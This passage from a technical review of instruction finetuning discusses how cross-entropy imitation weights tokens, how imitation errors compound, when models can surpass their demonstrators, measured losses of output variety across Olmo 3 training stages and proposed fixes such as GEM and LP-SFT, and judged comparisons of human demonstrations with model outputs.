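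Small datasets can also miss rare answers altogether. If 2 per cent of people would answer a certain kind of request in verse, a dataset with 30 such requests has about a 55 per cent chance of containing no verse. If it contains none, every training step lowers the probability of verse a little, although the base model may have been able to write it. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of variety both to neglecting infrequent patterns in the finetuning data and to forgetting what the model learned in pretraining. The size of the effect can't be derived from the formula, since it depends on the dataset and the length of training.

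### A harmless word and a dangerous digit

The loss does not measure how much harm a wrong token would do. Suppose the reference answer tells a parent how much medicine to give a child. The loss gives the digit that sets the dose no more weight than a word the demonstrator could equally well have replaced with another.

| | Probability of the reference word | Probability of the correct dose digit | Loss on the two tokens |
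|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The two losses are equal because each is −log 0.5 − log 0.9. But if the models sample their answers, model A gives the wrong dose one time in ten, and model B half the time. Always choosing the most probable token would help model B only as long as the correct digit remained the most probable.

Further training of model A would also mainly affect the choice of the harmless word, because the logit of a reference token moves in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.5 for the word and 0.1 for the dose. If demonstrators are evenly split between the two words, the updates to that choice cancel out in the long run.

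Long answers make the imbalance worse, because most of their tokens matter little individually. In an answer with 200 ordinary tokens, raising the probability of each from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the loss by about 2.5. Raising model B's probability of the correct dose to 1 lowers it by only 0.69. The loss can therefore fall because the wording is slightly better throughout, while the dose remains as unreliable as before.

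With unlimited data and a perfect match to the demonstrators, the model would get the dose right as often as they do. Real training stops well short of that point, so the loss determines which errors remain. To give the dose more weight, somebody has to mark the tokens that matter or judge the answer as a whole.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

When a finetuned model is used, it continues from its own text rather than a reference answer, so an early mistake leaves it with an opening that no demonstrator wrote. The same problem has long affected robots and game-playing programs trained by imitation. For example, if a car trained to imitate a good driver drifts towards the edge of the road, it gets into positions that the driver never showed it.

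Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound, with a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the learner's expected total cost over T steps, J(π*) is the expert's, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The learner's error rate, ε, is the average chance per step that it chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert's behaviour leads to. For a language model, a step is a token and those situations are prefixes of reference answers.

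If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If each error cost 1 and had no further consequences, the extra cost would be Tε, or 0.1. It can reach 10 when the average error rate comes entirely from the first step. An average of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10 per cent chance of a mistake on that step. If the learner never recovers from that mistake, all 100 steps go wrong, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

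Such cases exist, so nobody can improve the bound without adding assumptions. Ross and colleagues cite one by Kääriäinen that is close to text prediction, in which a program learns to predict each output from the correct previous one and then has to run on its own outputs. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

which comes to about 4.7 for the same ε and T. The formula fits a sequence in which one mistake makes everything after it wrong until another mistake happens to reverse it.

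Mistakes in most writing do less damage than that. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A poorly chosen adjective in a travel guide has a u of about 1. A wrong number in the second line of a calculation can have a much larger u, because it can spoil every line below it and an expert couldn't fix the answer without going back. However, the bound requires ε to be the error rate in situations that the *learner's* behaviour leads to, which ordinary demonstrations don't cover.

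Their method for covering them, DAgger, has the learner act and records the situations it gets into. The expert then shows what to do in each one, and the learner trains again on the old and new examples together. They used it to teach programs to drive in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. For a language model, people would have to read answers the model had started badly and continue them well in each round, which would make demonstrations considerably more expensive. Demonstrations in which the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it would be a cheaper way to teach recovery, but imitating them also makes the mistake more likely.

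### Whether longer answers need more demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of this pessimism comes from the way earlier analyses measured learning. Those analyses counted wrong actions. Language models train on log loss, which is the cross-entropy loss under another name, and Foster and colleagues prove a better guarantee for it. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then

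J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J now stands for reward, so higher is better. R is the largest total reward available, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses from. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

The length of the task enters the formula only through R. If a judge gives each answer one mark between 0 and 1, R is 1 and long answers need no more demonstrations than short ones. If every token can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the length and the bound grows in proportion to it. In both cases, the bound from counting wrong actions has an extra factor of the length.

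The proof depends on looking at whole answers. The expert and the learner write the same text until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is writing. A disagreement lowers the learner's reward by at most R. The log loss is minus the log of the probability that the learner gives the entire answer, so lowering it makes a disagreement anywhere in the answer less likely.

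This is consistent with the T²ε bound. An error rate of 0.001 per token over 100 tokens means a chance of up to 0.1 that the learner departs from the expert somewhere. If each token carries a reward of 1, the expected loss is again up to 10. Foster and colleagues add that, under their assumptions, the chance of departing anywhere depends on the number of demonstrations and not on the length of the answer. The error rate per token must then be lower for longer answers.

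Their assumptions only partly fit instruction finetuning. The guarantee requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, which language models do. It also requires an expert who always acts the same way, which rules out most groups of human writers. For an expert whose behaviour varies, Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. If every token is rewarded, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of the answer's length, even if the learner can ask the expert for corrections while writing. The growth is linear if no single action changes the eventual reward much. If each answer gets a single reward, the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on length.

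The remaining assumption, realizability, requires one of the candidate models to match the expert exactly. When none does, whether the shortfall grows with length again depends on how one measures the mismatch.

Foster and colleagues gave each imitator in their experiments the same architecture as its expert, so that a match was possible. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task on a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow when a transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to the expert having to be more complex to handle longer sequences. Language models may be unable to match the people they imitate, and people's long answers take more knowledge and planning than their short ones. Imitation therefore does not always make errors compound, but theory gives little reason to expect that they won't when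 a model imitates long answers written by many different people.

### Whether a model can surpass its demonstrators

It seems that a model trained to write as its demonstrators do could never outperform them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for one idealised case, in which a randomly chosen expert answers each question and the model fits the results perfectly. The model's answers then have the same distribution as the experts' pooled answers, so its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

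The proof assumes that the model samples its answers at the probabilities it learned. Developers often lower the temperature τ, which changes the probability of each option to

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all options y′. Suppose 60 per cent of demonstrators answer a question correctly and the rest all give the same wrong answer. At a temperature of 1 the model is right 60 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it is right 69 per cent of the time and at 0.1 about 98 per cent, and if it simply picks the most probable answer it is always right. Over many such questions it would beat every demonstrator who is right 60 per cent of the time, because it effectively takes a majority vote among them.

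When errors are scattered, the correct answer can be the most probable output without a majority. For example, if 40 per cent of demonstrators are right and the other 60 per cent are split equally among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on game records from the website Lichess, keeping only games between players rated at or below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record and received no rules, board positions or ratings. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

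At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass their players. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent, and raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea of a vote, since weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder in different ways.

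The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games varied too little. In common positions, moves varied less in the 1500 dataset than in the other two. They say that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. The players rated 1500 apparently all lack some of the same skill, so the model could not learn it from their games.

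Voting can't remove an error that most demonstrators share, and it can make a shared error more frequent. If 40 per cent of people know the right answer to a question and 45 per cent hold the same misconception, a model that samples answers in those proportions is right 40 per cent of the time, while one that picks the most probable answer is always wrong. Shared errors are common in finetuning data. Writers grow up with the same popular myths and work from the same guidelines, and when one model generates all the answers, its systematic errors appear throughout the dataset.

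Voting also works only when many people can give the same answer, as they can with a chess move or a date. No two people will write the same story about a dog and a grasshopper. On such a task, a low temperature favours the most typical wording at each step, which doesn't necessarily produce the best story. If one demonstrator in a hundred writes brilliantly, a model that imitates them all faithfully does so one time in a hundred, and probably less often at a low temperature. The ceiling is therefore hardest to exceed on open-ended tasks, and lowering the temperature, the usual way to exceed it elsewhere, reduces variety.

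Models can also surpass individual demonstrators in breadth. If doctors write the medical answers in a dataset and lawyers the legal ones, a model that equals each group on its own subject will beat both on a mixed exam, even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for experts who answer every question but guess at random outside their field. In that case, a low temperature is enough to recover the answer of the expert who knows it. Their idealised proof leaves out pretraining, which may give a finetuned model facts that its demonstrators don't know. The model can use these facts on instructions for which it has no reference answer to copy.

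These exceptions show that imitators can sometimes surpass their demonstrators, but not by very much. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect they describe removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### When the model lacks the demonstrator's abilities

Imitation can also leave a model much worse than its demonstrators, even when it could have done the task well in its own way. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on controlling AI systems, Paul Christiano argues that differences between human and machine abilities undermine the main attraction of a system that copies its user, which is that it should never do anything the user wouldn't do.

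His example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, because this maximises the chance that the two do the same thing and makes the robot's behaviour as hard as possible to tell from the person's.

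Cross-entropy leads to almost the same result. Suppose the robot can complete a fast stack at most 1 per cent of the time, so it must divide the other 99 per cent between failing and stacking slowly. The demonstrations contain some failures but no slow stacks, so moving any probability from failing to slow stacking raises the loss. The loss is lowest when the robot fails 99 per cent of the time, even though everyone would rather it stacked slowly and succeeded.

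A language model can be in the robot's position. An expert may do a sum in their head and write down only the result, while the model would get it right only by writing out the steps. Training the model to imitate the expert then teaches it to guess. The expert could avoid this by writing out the steps, but they would have to know that the model needs them. Schulman and Goldberg's argument about unknown facts has the same structure.

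Christiano's response is to fall back on maximising either results or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He is wary of the problems this brings and thinks direct imitation is still worth trying to repair. But a rater watching the robot could give full marks to a slow, successful stack, even though no person had demonstrated one.

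## Measurements of output variety on tasks with many good answers

In theory, finetuning preserves the variety of the demonstrators' answers if there is enough data, and reduces it if a model trains repeatedly on one answer per instruction. To find out which happens in practice, researchers sample many answers to the same instruction before and after finetuning, and measure how much the answers in each set differ from one another.

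### How to measure variety

The simplest measures compare wording. Self-BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much each answer overlaps with the model's other answers to the same prompt, so a low score means high variety. EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams) counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the whole set of answers and corrects for length.

Such measures can miss a loss of variety in meaning. Suppose someone asks for a tip on falling asleep. "Put your phone away an hour before bed" and "Stop using screens sixty minutes ahead of sleep" share no words but give the same tip. "Try a hot bath before bed" and "Try a dull book before bed" share four of their six words but give different tips.

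To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model that turns each answer into a vector, called a sentence embedding, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. For K answers with vectors e_1 … e_K, the variety is the average distance between them:

D = 1 − (average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of different answers)

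The Vendi score uses the same cosines to estimate an effective number of distinct answers. Researchers put the cosines in a K-by-K table, divide every entry by K and calculate the table's eigenvalues λ_1 … λ_K. These add up to 1 and describe how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16, but scores in between are harder to interpret. Eight copies of one answer and eight of an unrelated one score 2.0, while sixteen slightly different answers, with a cosine of 0.88 for every pair, score almost the same, at 1.9.

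### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output variety after each training stage of Olmo 3, whose developers released the model at every stage. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, coding and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

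The versions belong to three lineages that share a base model. The Think models were finetuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then trained with DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models started from the Think model after its supervised finetuning. They were trained on another 2.2 million examples, from more sources and without the reasoning, before their own DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning text before measuring, so the results cover only final answers.

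Averaged over the tasks, the effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The next table gives the distance at several stages as a percentage of the base model's. The single-task rows are calculated from the distances that Karouzos and colleagues report.

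| Task | Think after SFT | Think finished | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO | Instruct finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | 38% | 38% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 44% | 37% | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 25% | 22% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Users' requests (WildBench) | 48% | 52% | 39% | 36% | 35% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 20% | 20% | 63% | 18% | 18% |
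| Algebra (MATH) | 37% | 42% | 90% | 49% | 39% |

The Think models lost variety almost entirely in supervised finetuning. The Instruct models began that stage with 38 per cent of the base model's variety and finished it with 62 per cent, so in their case imitating reference answers increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader sources probably explain the increase, but acknowledge that it may also be a general effect of retraining a model that has become so uniform. DPO then removed most of the recovered variety.

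They conclude that the composition of the data determines the stage at which variety disappears, and that broader data shifts the sharpest drop to DPO. This conclusion fits the summaries and the algebra much better than the open-ended tasks. The second round of finetuning raised variety on stories only from 44 to 51 per cent, and lowered it on users' requests. On tasks with many good answers, both lineages had lost most of their variety by the end of supervised finetuning, and the broader sources made little difference.

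On the story prompts, variety in wording, measured by EAD, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model was telling similar stories in varied words. Part of the rise in EAD may come from the base model repeating phrases within a story, which lowers EAD even if the stories have little in common.

### Quality gained while variety fell

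A base model's variety includes bad answers, so losing some of it can be an improvement. GPT-4.1 mini, used as the judge, rated the finished Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety on stories, but their stories were rated above the base model's only about half the time. Their rewards did not cover story writing, so nothing in their training favoured better or more uniform stories.

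Separating useful losses of variety from harmful ones requires a way to identify good answers. IFEval has automatic checks for this, and of the tasks that do, it is the closest to open-ended. Stories have no equivalent check. Among the IFEval answers that met the constraints, the average distance fell from 0.333 for the base model to 0.187 for Think and 0.155 for Instruct. The distances for all answers were almost the same, at 0.349, 0.196 and 0.154. Most of the variety lost on this task was therefore among acceptable answers.

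Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning makes the final answers more uniform, by making the Think models answer without it. They report that variety did not recover on any task. That is roughly true of stories and contested topics, but their figures for summaries contradict it. On Reddit posts, removing the reasoning doubled the average distance between the finished Think model's summaries from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse. The judge preferred 38 per cent of them to the reference summary with reasoning, and 12.5 per cent without it.

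### Questions where people's values differ

The losses were especially large on PRISM, a set of prompts on contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's 78 per cent loss to its having only two teachers, which could not represent the range of views. But Instruct, which had broader sources, also lost 78 per cent. Because Instruct began from the Think model, it is unclear from this result whether broader data from the start would have helped.

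A drop in the distance between answers does not show which views disappeared. If a model always responded to a question about abortion by setting out several positions fairly, its 16 answers would be similar even though none left out a major view. To compare what the answers said, Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. On its scale, 0 means that the answers imply each other, 1 that they are neutral, and anything higher that they contradict each other on balance. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still disagreed slightly, but the researchers could not tell whether they expressed different opinions or were just inconsistent.

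TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, is a clearer case of loss without benefit. Think lost 79 per cent of its variety on this test, and its accuracy fell from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent.

### The earlier OLMo study that pointed to preference optimisation

Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) measured variety in stories written by the earlier OLMo and OLMo 2 models and found that DPO, the preference optimisation stage, reduced it most. The order of the stages could explain much of the difference from Olmo 3's Think models, because DPO can only remove variety that remains after supervised finetuning. OLMo 2's finetuning data came from a mixture of many sources, like Tülu 3's, so its models probably had more variety left when DPO began.

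Karouzos and colleagues give a reason why DPO would then remove so much variety. DPO trains a model to separate a preferred answer from a rejected one. When a model's answers are already nearly uniform, the two are close together and the training signal is weak, but in a model with more variety DPO can lower the probability of the less usual answers much further.

On stories, however, even the Instruct model lost 49 per cent of the base model's variety by the end of supervised finetuning and only 9 points more in DPO. This may be because it started as a Think model. A proper comparison of the stages would require finetuning the same base model directly on narrow data and, separately, on broad data, then applying the same DPO to both models. Neither study did this, and differences in measures and sampling settings could also have affected the results.

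### Variety approaching the level of the training data

A comparison with the base model shows whether variety fell, but not whether it fell below that of the people the model was meant to imitate. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, made the second comparison. They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution p over possible answers a, this collision probability is

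C(p) = Σ p(a)²

and 1/C(p) is the equivalent number of equally likely answers. If q is the model's distribution and p the people's, the ratio R = C(q)/C(p) is above 1 when the model's answers vary too little and below 1 when they vary too much.

In the earlier example, demonstrators chose three puppy names with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. These shares give a collision probability of 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equally likely names. A model that gives the names probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a collision probability of 0.815, equivalent to 1.2 names, so R is about 2.1.

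Small datasets can reduce variety even when training has no bias towards any answer. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and training on a small sample gives a model probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, favouring one answer half the time and the other answer the rest. Averaged over many training runs, the probabilities are correct. Each single model, however, has a collision probability of 0.58, against 0.5 for the people. Skobelev and colleagues generalise this in a formula for the average of R over repeated training runs:

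E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)) / C(p)

Here b(a) is the average error in the probability of answer a. The variance and the squared bias can only raise R, but the last term can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people favour most, as happens if it starts with its probability spread over many answers. A finetuned model can therefore have too much variety as well as too little.

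They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) is the forward divergence that cross-entropy training minimises. As that divergence approaches zero, the model's variety must approach the people's. The bound is of little use for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 2, which gives a bound of about 1.4, although the gap can never exceed 1.

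To test the formula, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small transformers on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. The variety of the models' outputs was too low in most cases and too high in some, and it approached the correct level as the data grew.

They then finetuned four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, and gave a survey question with its options. The model replied with one letter. Before this finetuning, three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers varied much less than people's. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a median ratio close to 1.

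With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey. The models also learned the right distribution as well as the right amount of variety. The share of probability on the wrong options typically fell from 32–76 per cent to 6–11 per cent after training on all the data. The ratios stayed between 1.01 and 1.05 when the researchers compared the models with respondents left out of training.

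Smaller datasets could make matters worse. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to as much as 2.22 before it recovered.

The third experiment used programs, which are longer and have many correct versions. The researchers finetuned the same models on accepted Python solutions from CodeNet, an archive of programming contests with nearly 1.8 million such solutions to about 3,100 problems. They measured how many changes it takes to turn one program's structure into another's. The ratio moved towards 1 for all four models, from 1.64 to 0.97 for the least varied and from 0.74 to 0.92 for the most varied. These figures include only valid Python, which made up 13.5 per cent of Qwen3.5-4B's outputs before finetuning and 89.7 per cent afterwards. Its starting figure is therefore based on a small and perhaps unusual part of its output.

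### What could reconcile the results

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Olmo 3's Think model was trained on 2.3 million examples, so a lack of data does not explain its loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the reference answers, which came from two models. If those answers were much alike, a model that matched them well would be just as uniform. However, they did not measure how varied the two models' answers were, so it is unknown whether the Think model's answers are more or less varied.

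The number of answers per question also matters. CodeNet has about 580 accepted Python solutions per problem, whereas an instruction dataset usually has one reference answer per request. However, a model may not need many answers to the same prompt. With 3,000 training examples, the survey models could not have trained on most of the more than 18,000 combinations of question and social group in the largest test, so they must have generalised from similar prompts. But the surveys used the same few hundred questions for everyone. Requests for stories or advice are far less alike, so a model has less chance to learn from other prompts how much the answers to a given one should vary.

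Klypa and Cherednichenko finetuned six models on Alpaca's pairs, with no preference training afterwards. Alpaca has one answer per instruction, and a single model wrote all the answers. On short open-ended prompts, Self-BLEU rose for all six finetuned models, for example from 13.9 to 45.0 for OLMo 2 13B. Supervised finetuning can therefore reduce variety on its own, at least when the references come from one source. The experiment can't separate the effect of having one source from that of having one answer per instruction.

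The convergence result also applies only to imitation. DPO and reinforcement learning optimise a different objective, and Skobelev and colleagues point out that a gap caused by the objective can remain however much data a developer collects. Their experiments do not settle whether imitation preserves variety in long prose. One could test this directly by finetuning a model on many human stories per prompt and comparing its stories with those of other human writers.

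### GEM and other changes to the loss

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but according to Karouzos and colleagues' review of earlier work, it can't recover what training removed. Several groups have changed the training instead. GEM, the loss that Li and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of training on a single reference, adds a term to cross-entropy that discourages the model from concentrating its probability. For one reference token y it is

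L = −log p(y) + Σ p_β(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. p_β is a copy of the model's distribution, sharpened with a temperature β between 0 and 1. Training treats this copy as fixed when it works out each update.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM updates the model exactly as cross-entropy on the sharpened copy would, apart from a constant factor. If the model gives the reference token "coffee" a probability of 0.8 and "tea" 0.2, cross-entropy raises the logit of "coffee" in proportion to 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. With β at 0.5, the sharpened copy gives "coffee" 0.94, so GEM raises its logit in proportion to only 0.06. GEM's updates therefore become much smaller while the model still gives "tea" some probability.

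GEM does not remove the problem of having only one reference answer. If training continued indefinitely, the model would still end up giving all its probability to the reference token, so the benefit depends on stopping early. With many demonstrators, GEM would make the model's answers more evenly spread than theirs. If 60 per cent of them wrote "coffee" and 40 per cent "tea", a β of 0.5 would lead the model to produce "coffee" 55 per cent of the time and "tea" 45 per cent.

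Klypa and Cherednichenko compared GEM with other losses, including their own, TOFU, which combines GEM with extra weight for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The table gives their results for OLMo 2 13B finetuned on Alpaca. A judge model scored the coherence, consistency and fluency of each answer from 0 to 5.

| Training | Stories: Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Stories: quality | Short prompts: Self-BLEU | Short prompts: quality |
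|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

GEM restored most of the lost variety in wording but lowered quality by about 0.2 points, and TOFU restored slightly more with the same drop in quality. λ-PR, a loss that reweights tokens by their probability, produced by far the most varied answers, but their quality was below the base model's. Self-BLEU measures only wording, which could vary while the stories stay the same. On NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier to count answers with different content, TOFU gave the most variety. The quality scores cover fluency and coherence, so they might not reflect whether stories became duller or more inventive.

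### LP-SFT

*LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss to preserve the relative probabilities the base model gives to alternatives to the reference token. At each position, the penalty applies to the base model's ten most probable tokens, leaving out the reference token. Suppose the base model gives the reference token a probability of 0.2 and three alternatives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If training raises the reference token to 0.8, the penalty is smallest when the alternatives share the remaining 0.2 in the same proportions, as 0.1, 0.075 and 0.025.

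This stops training from eliminating one alternative while keeping another. But the penalty doesn't depend on the alternatives' total probability, so cross-entropy can still lower all their probabilities together. LP-SFT may therefore preserve the order of a model's alternatives without making the model use them often.

On Qwen3-14B, the measured benefit of LP-SFT was mostly that the model lost less of its existing ability. After finetuning on a mixture of general instructions, code and mathematics, the model solved 51.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems on a single attempt with cross-entropy, 47.9 with GEM and 64.2 with LP-SFT. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 85.8, 85.8 and 89.2 per cent at least once. Before this finetuning, it scored higher, at 69.5 per cent with one attempt and 89.4 per cent with 16. These problems have one right answer, and success over 16 attempts can rise because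 each attempt is better or because the attempts differ more. LP-SFT's gain was larger for single attempts, which suggests that accuracy explains more of the gain over 16 attempts than variety does.

### Other answers to the same prompt

Another approach, trajectory-mixed supervision (2026), adds outputs from earlier versions of the model being finetuned to the reference answers. This keeps the targets closer to what the model would write anyway and gives it more than one way to answer an instruction. The method can't add styles that the model never produces. It was designed mainly to prevent forgetting and was tested on mathematics and instruction following, so the results give little indication of whether it keeps stories varied.

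Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, trained models to write more varied stories. They measured how much each answer in their training data differed from the others to the same prompt, and gave unusual answers more weight in DPO and a related preference method. The models therefore learned most from answers that were both preferred and uncommon. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the variety of a human-written dataset. Its quality was similar to that of GPT-4o and only slightly lower than with ordinary preference training.

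The weighting requires several answers to each prompt, so developers who use it usually have to collect more answers, which adds to the cost of the data.

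## Judged comparisons of human demonstrations with model outputs

The Stanford slides' claim that "humans generate suboptimal answers" is easy to test in principle, by having a model answer a prompt that already has a human answer and asking judges which answer is better. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2020, and judges have often preferred the model's answer. What that preference means for instruction finetuning depends on where the human answer came from and what the judges could check.

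### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, finetuned models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. They then trained the models further with RLHF on hired labellers' judgements. Labellers also compared the finished models' summaries with the users' own.

Models trained only to imitate posters' summaries came close to the posters' level but did not pass it, while RLHF models went well beyond it. An imitation-trained model with about 13 billion parameters beat the poster's summary in 43 per cent of comparisons. An RLHF model with about 1.3 billion parameters won 61 per cent of its comparisons, and one with 6.7 billion won about 70 per cent. When labellers scored summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the top mark to 45 per cent of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, 23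 per cent of the posters' and 20 per cent of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size.

The posters, however, had a different task from the one the labellers judged. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a summary that conveys the post to someone who can't read it, whereas a Reddit user adds a line or two to a post that everyone can read. In one of their examples, a young man asks for tips before his first ever date. He once had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. His own summary calls it a first date after three years in a relationship, which would mislead someone who hadn't read the post. The RLHF model wrote that he was going on his first ever date and cycling to the beach.

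Labellers also spent thousands of hours on the judgements, with training and regular feedback, while the demonstrations were free. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test of imitation would have needed similar labeller time for writing good summaries, but they considered this prohibitively expensive. Their result shows that careful judgements can beat carelessly written demonstrations, but it doesn't establish whether they would also beat careful ones.

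### InstructGPT, Anthropic's hired writers and Llama 2

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, wrote the demonstrations. The finetuning set covered about 13,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked model outputs for about 33,000.

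Ouyang and colleagues finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the demonstrations, 13,000 prompts with purpose-written answers, and used the result as a baseline. InstructGPT's answers beat the baseline's 73.4 per cent of the time. Versions of GPT-3 finetuned on FLAN or T0 data beat it 29.8 and 26.8 per cent of the time, respectively, although each had trained on about a million examples. The demonstrations were therefore better training material for customers' requests than the much larger sets of reused records.

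This doesn't show that the answers in the FLAN and T0 data were bad. Ouyang and colleagues point out that those datasets contain few open-ended tasks, which made up most of the customers' requests, and that their inputs are less varied.

The labellers in InstructGPT compared model outputs with one another, not with the demonstrations, so their rankings do not show that models write better than the labellers did. A model finetuned on demonstrations can write worse than the people who produced them, so another model can outperform it without outperforming those people. The ranking does not seem to be explained by the fact that the labellers had helped produce the training data, since a separate group who had produced none of it had similar preferences.

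Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic compared their model directly with human writers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They hired freelancers with a record of successful work to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They then removed the writer's last answer, generated 17 replacements with their model and kept the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred this answer to the writer's in 56 per cent of comparisons, and in 51 per cent when the answer came from a version of the assistant trained only to be helpful.

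Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result. They thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and few of the conversations resembled requests that would benefit a real user much. They say they could probably have come up with many questions that people would answer better than the models, and they expected their models to fall well short of a sophisticated human assistant working over chat. Even on the easy prompts, the writers won 44 per cent of the comparisons, so a developer who kept the better answer to each prompt would keep many from both the writers and the models.

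In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta report a similar but less formal check, in which they compared 180 human-written answers with samples from a model finetuned on such answers. The samples were often competitive, so the developers concluded that they could put more of their annotation effort into preference data. "Competitive" is a weaker claim than "better", and the developers judged the answers themselves. Their reasoning is still sound as far as it goes, because once a model writes about as well as its demonstrators, it gains little on those tasks from more demonstrations of the same quality.

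### References from news sites and translation datasets

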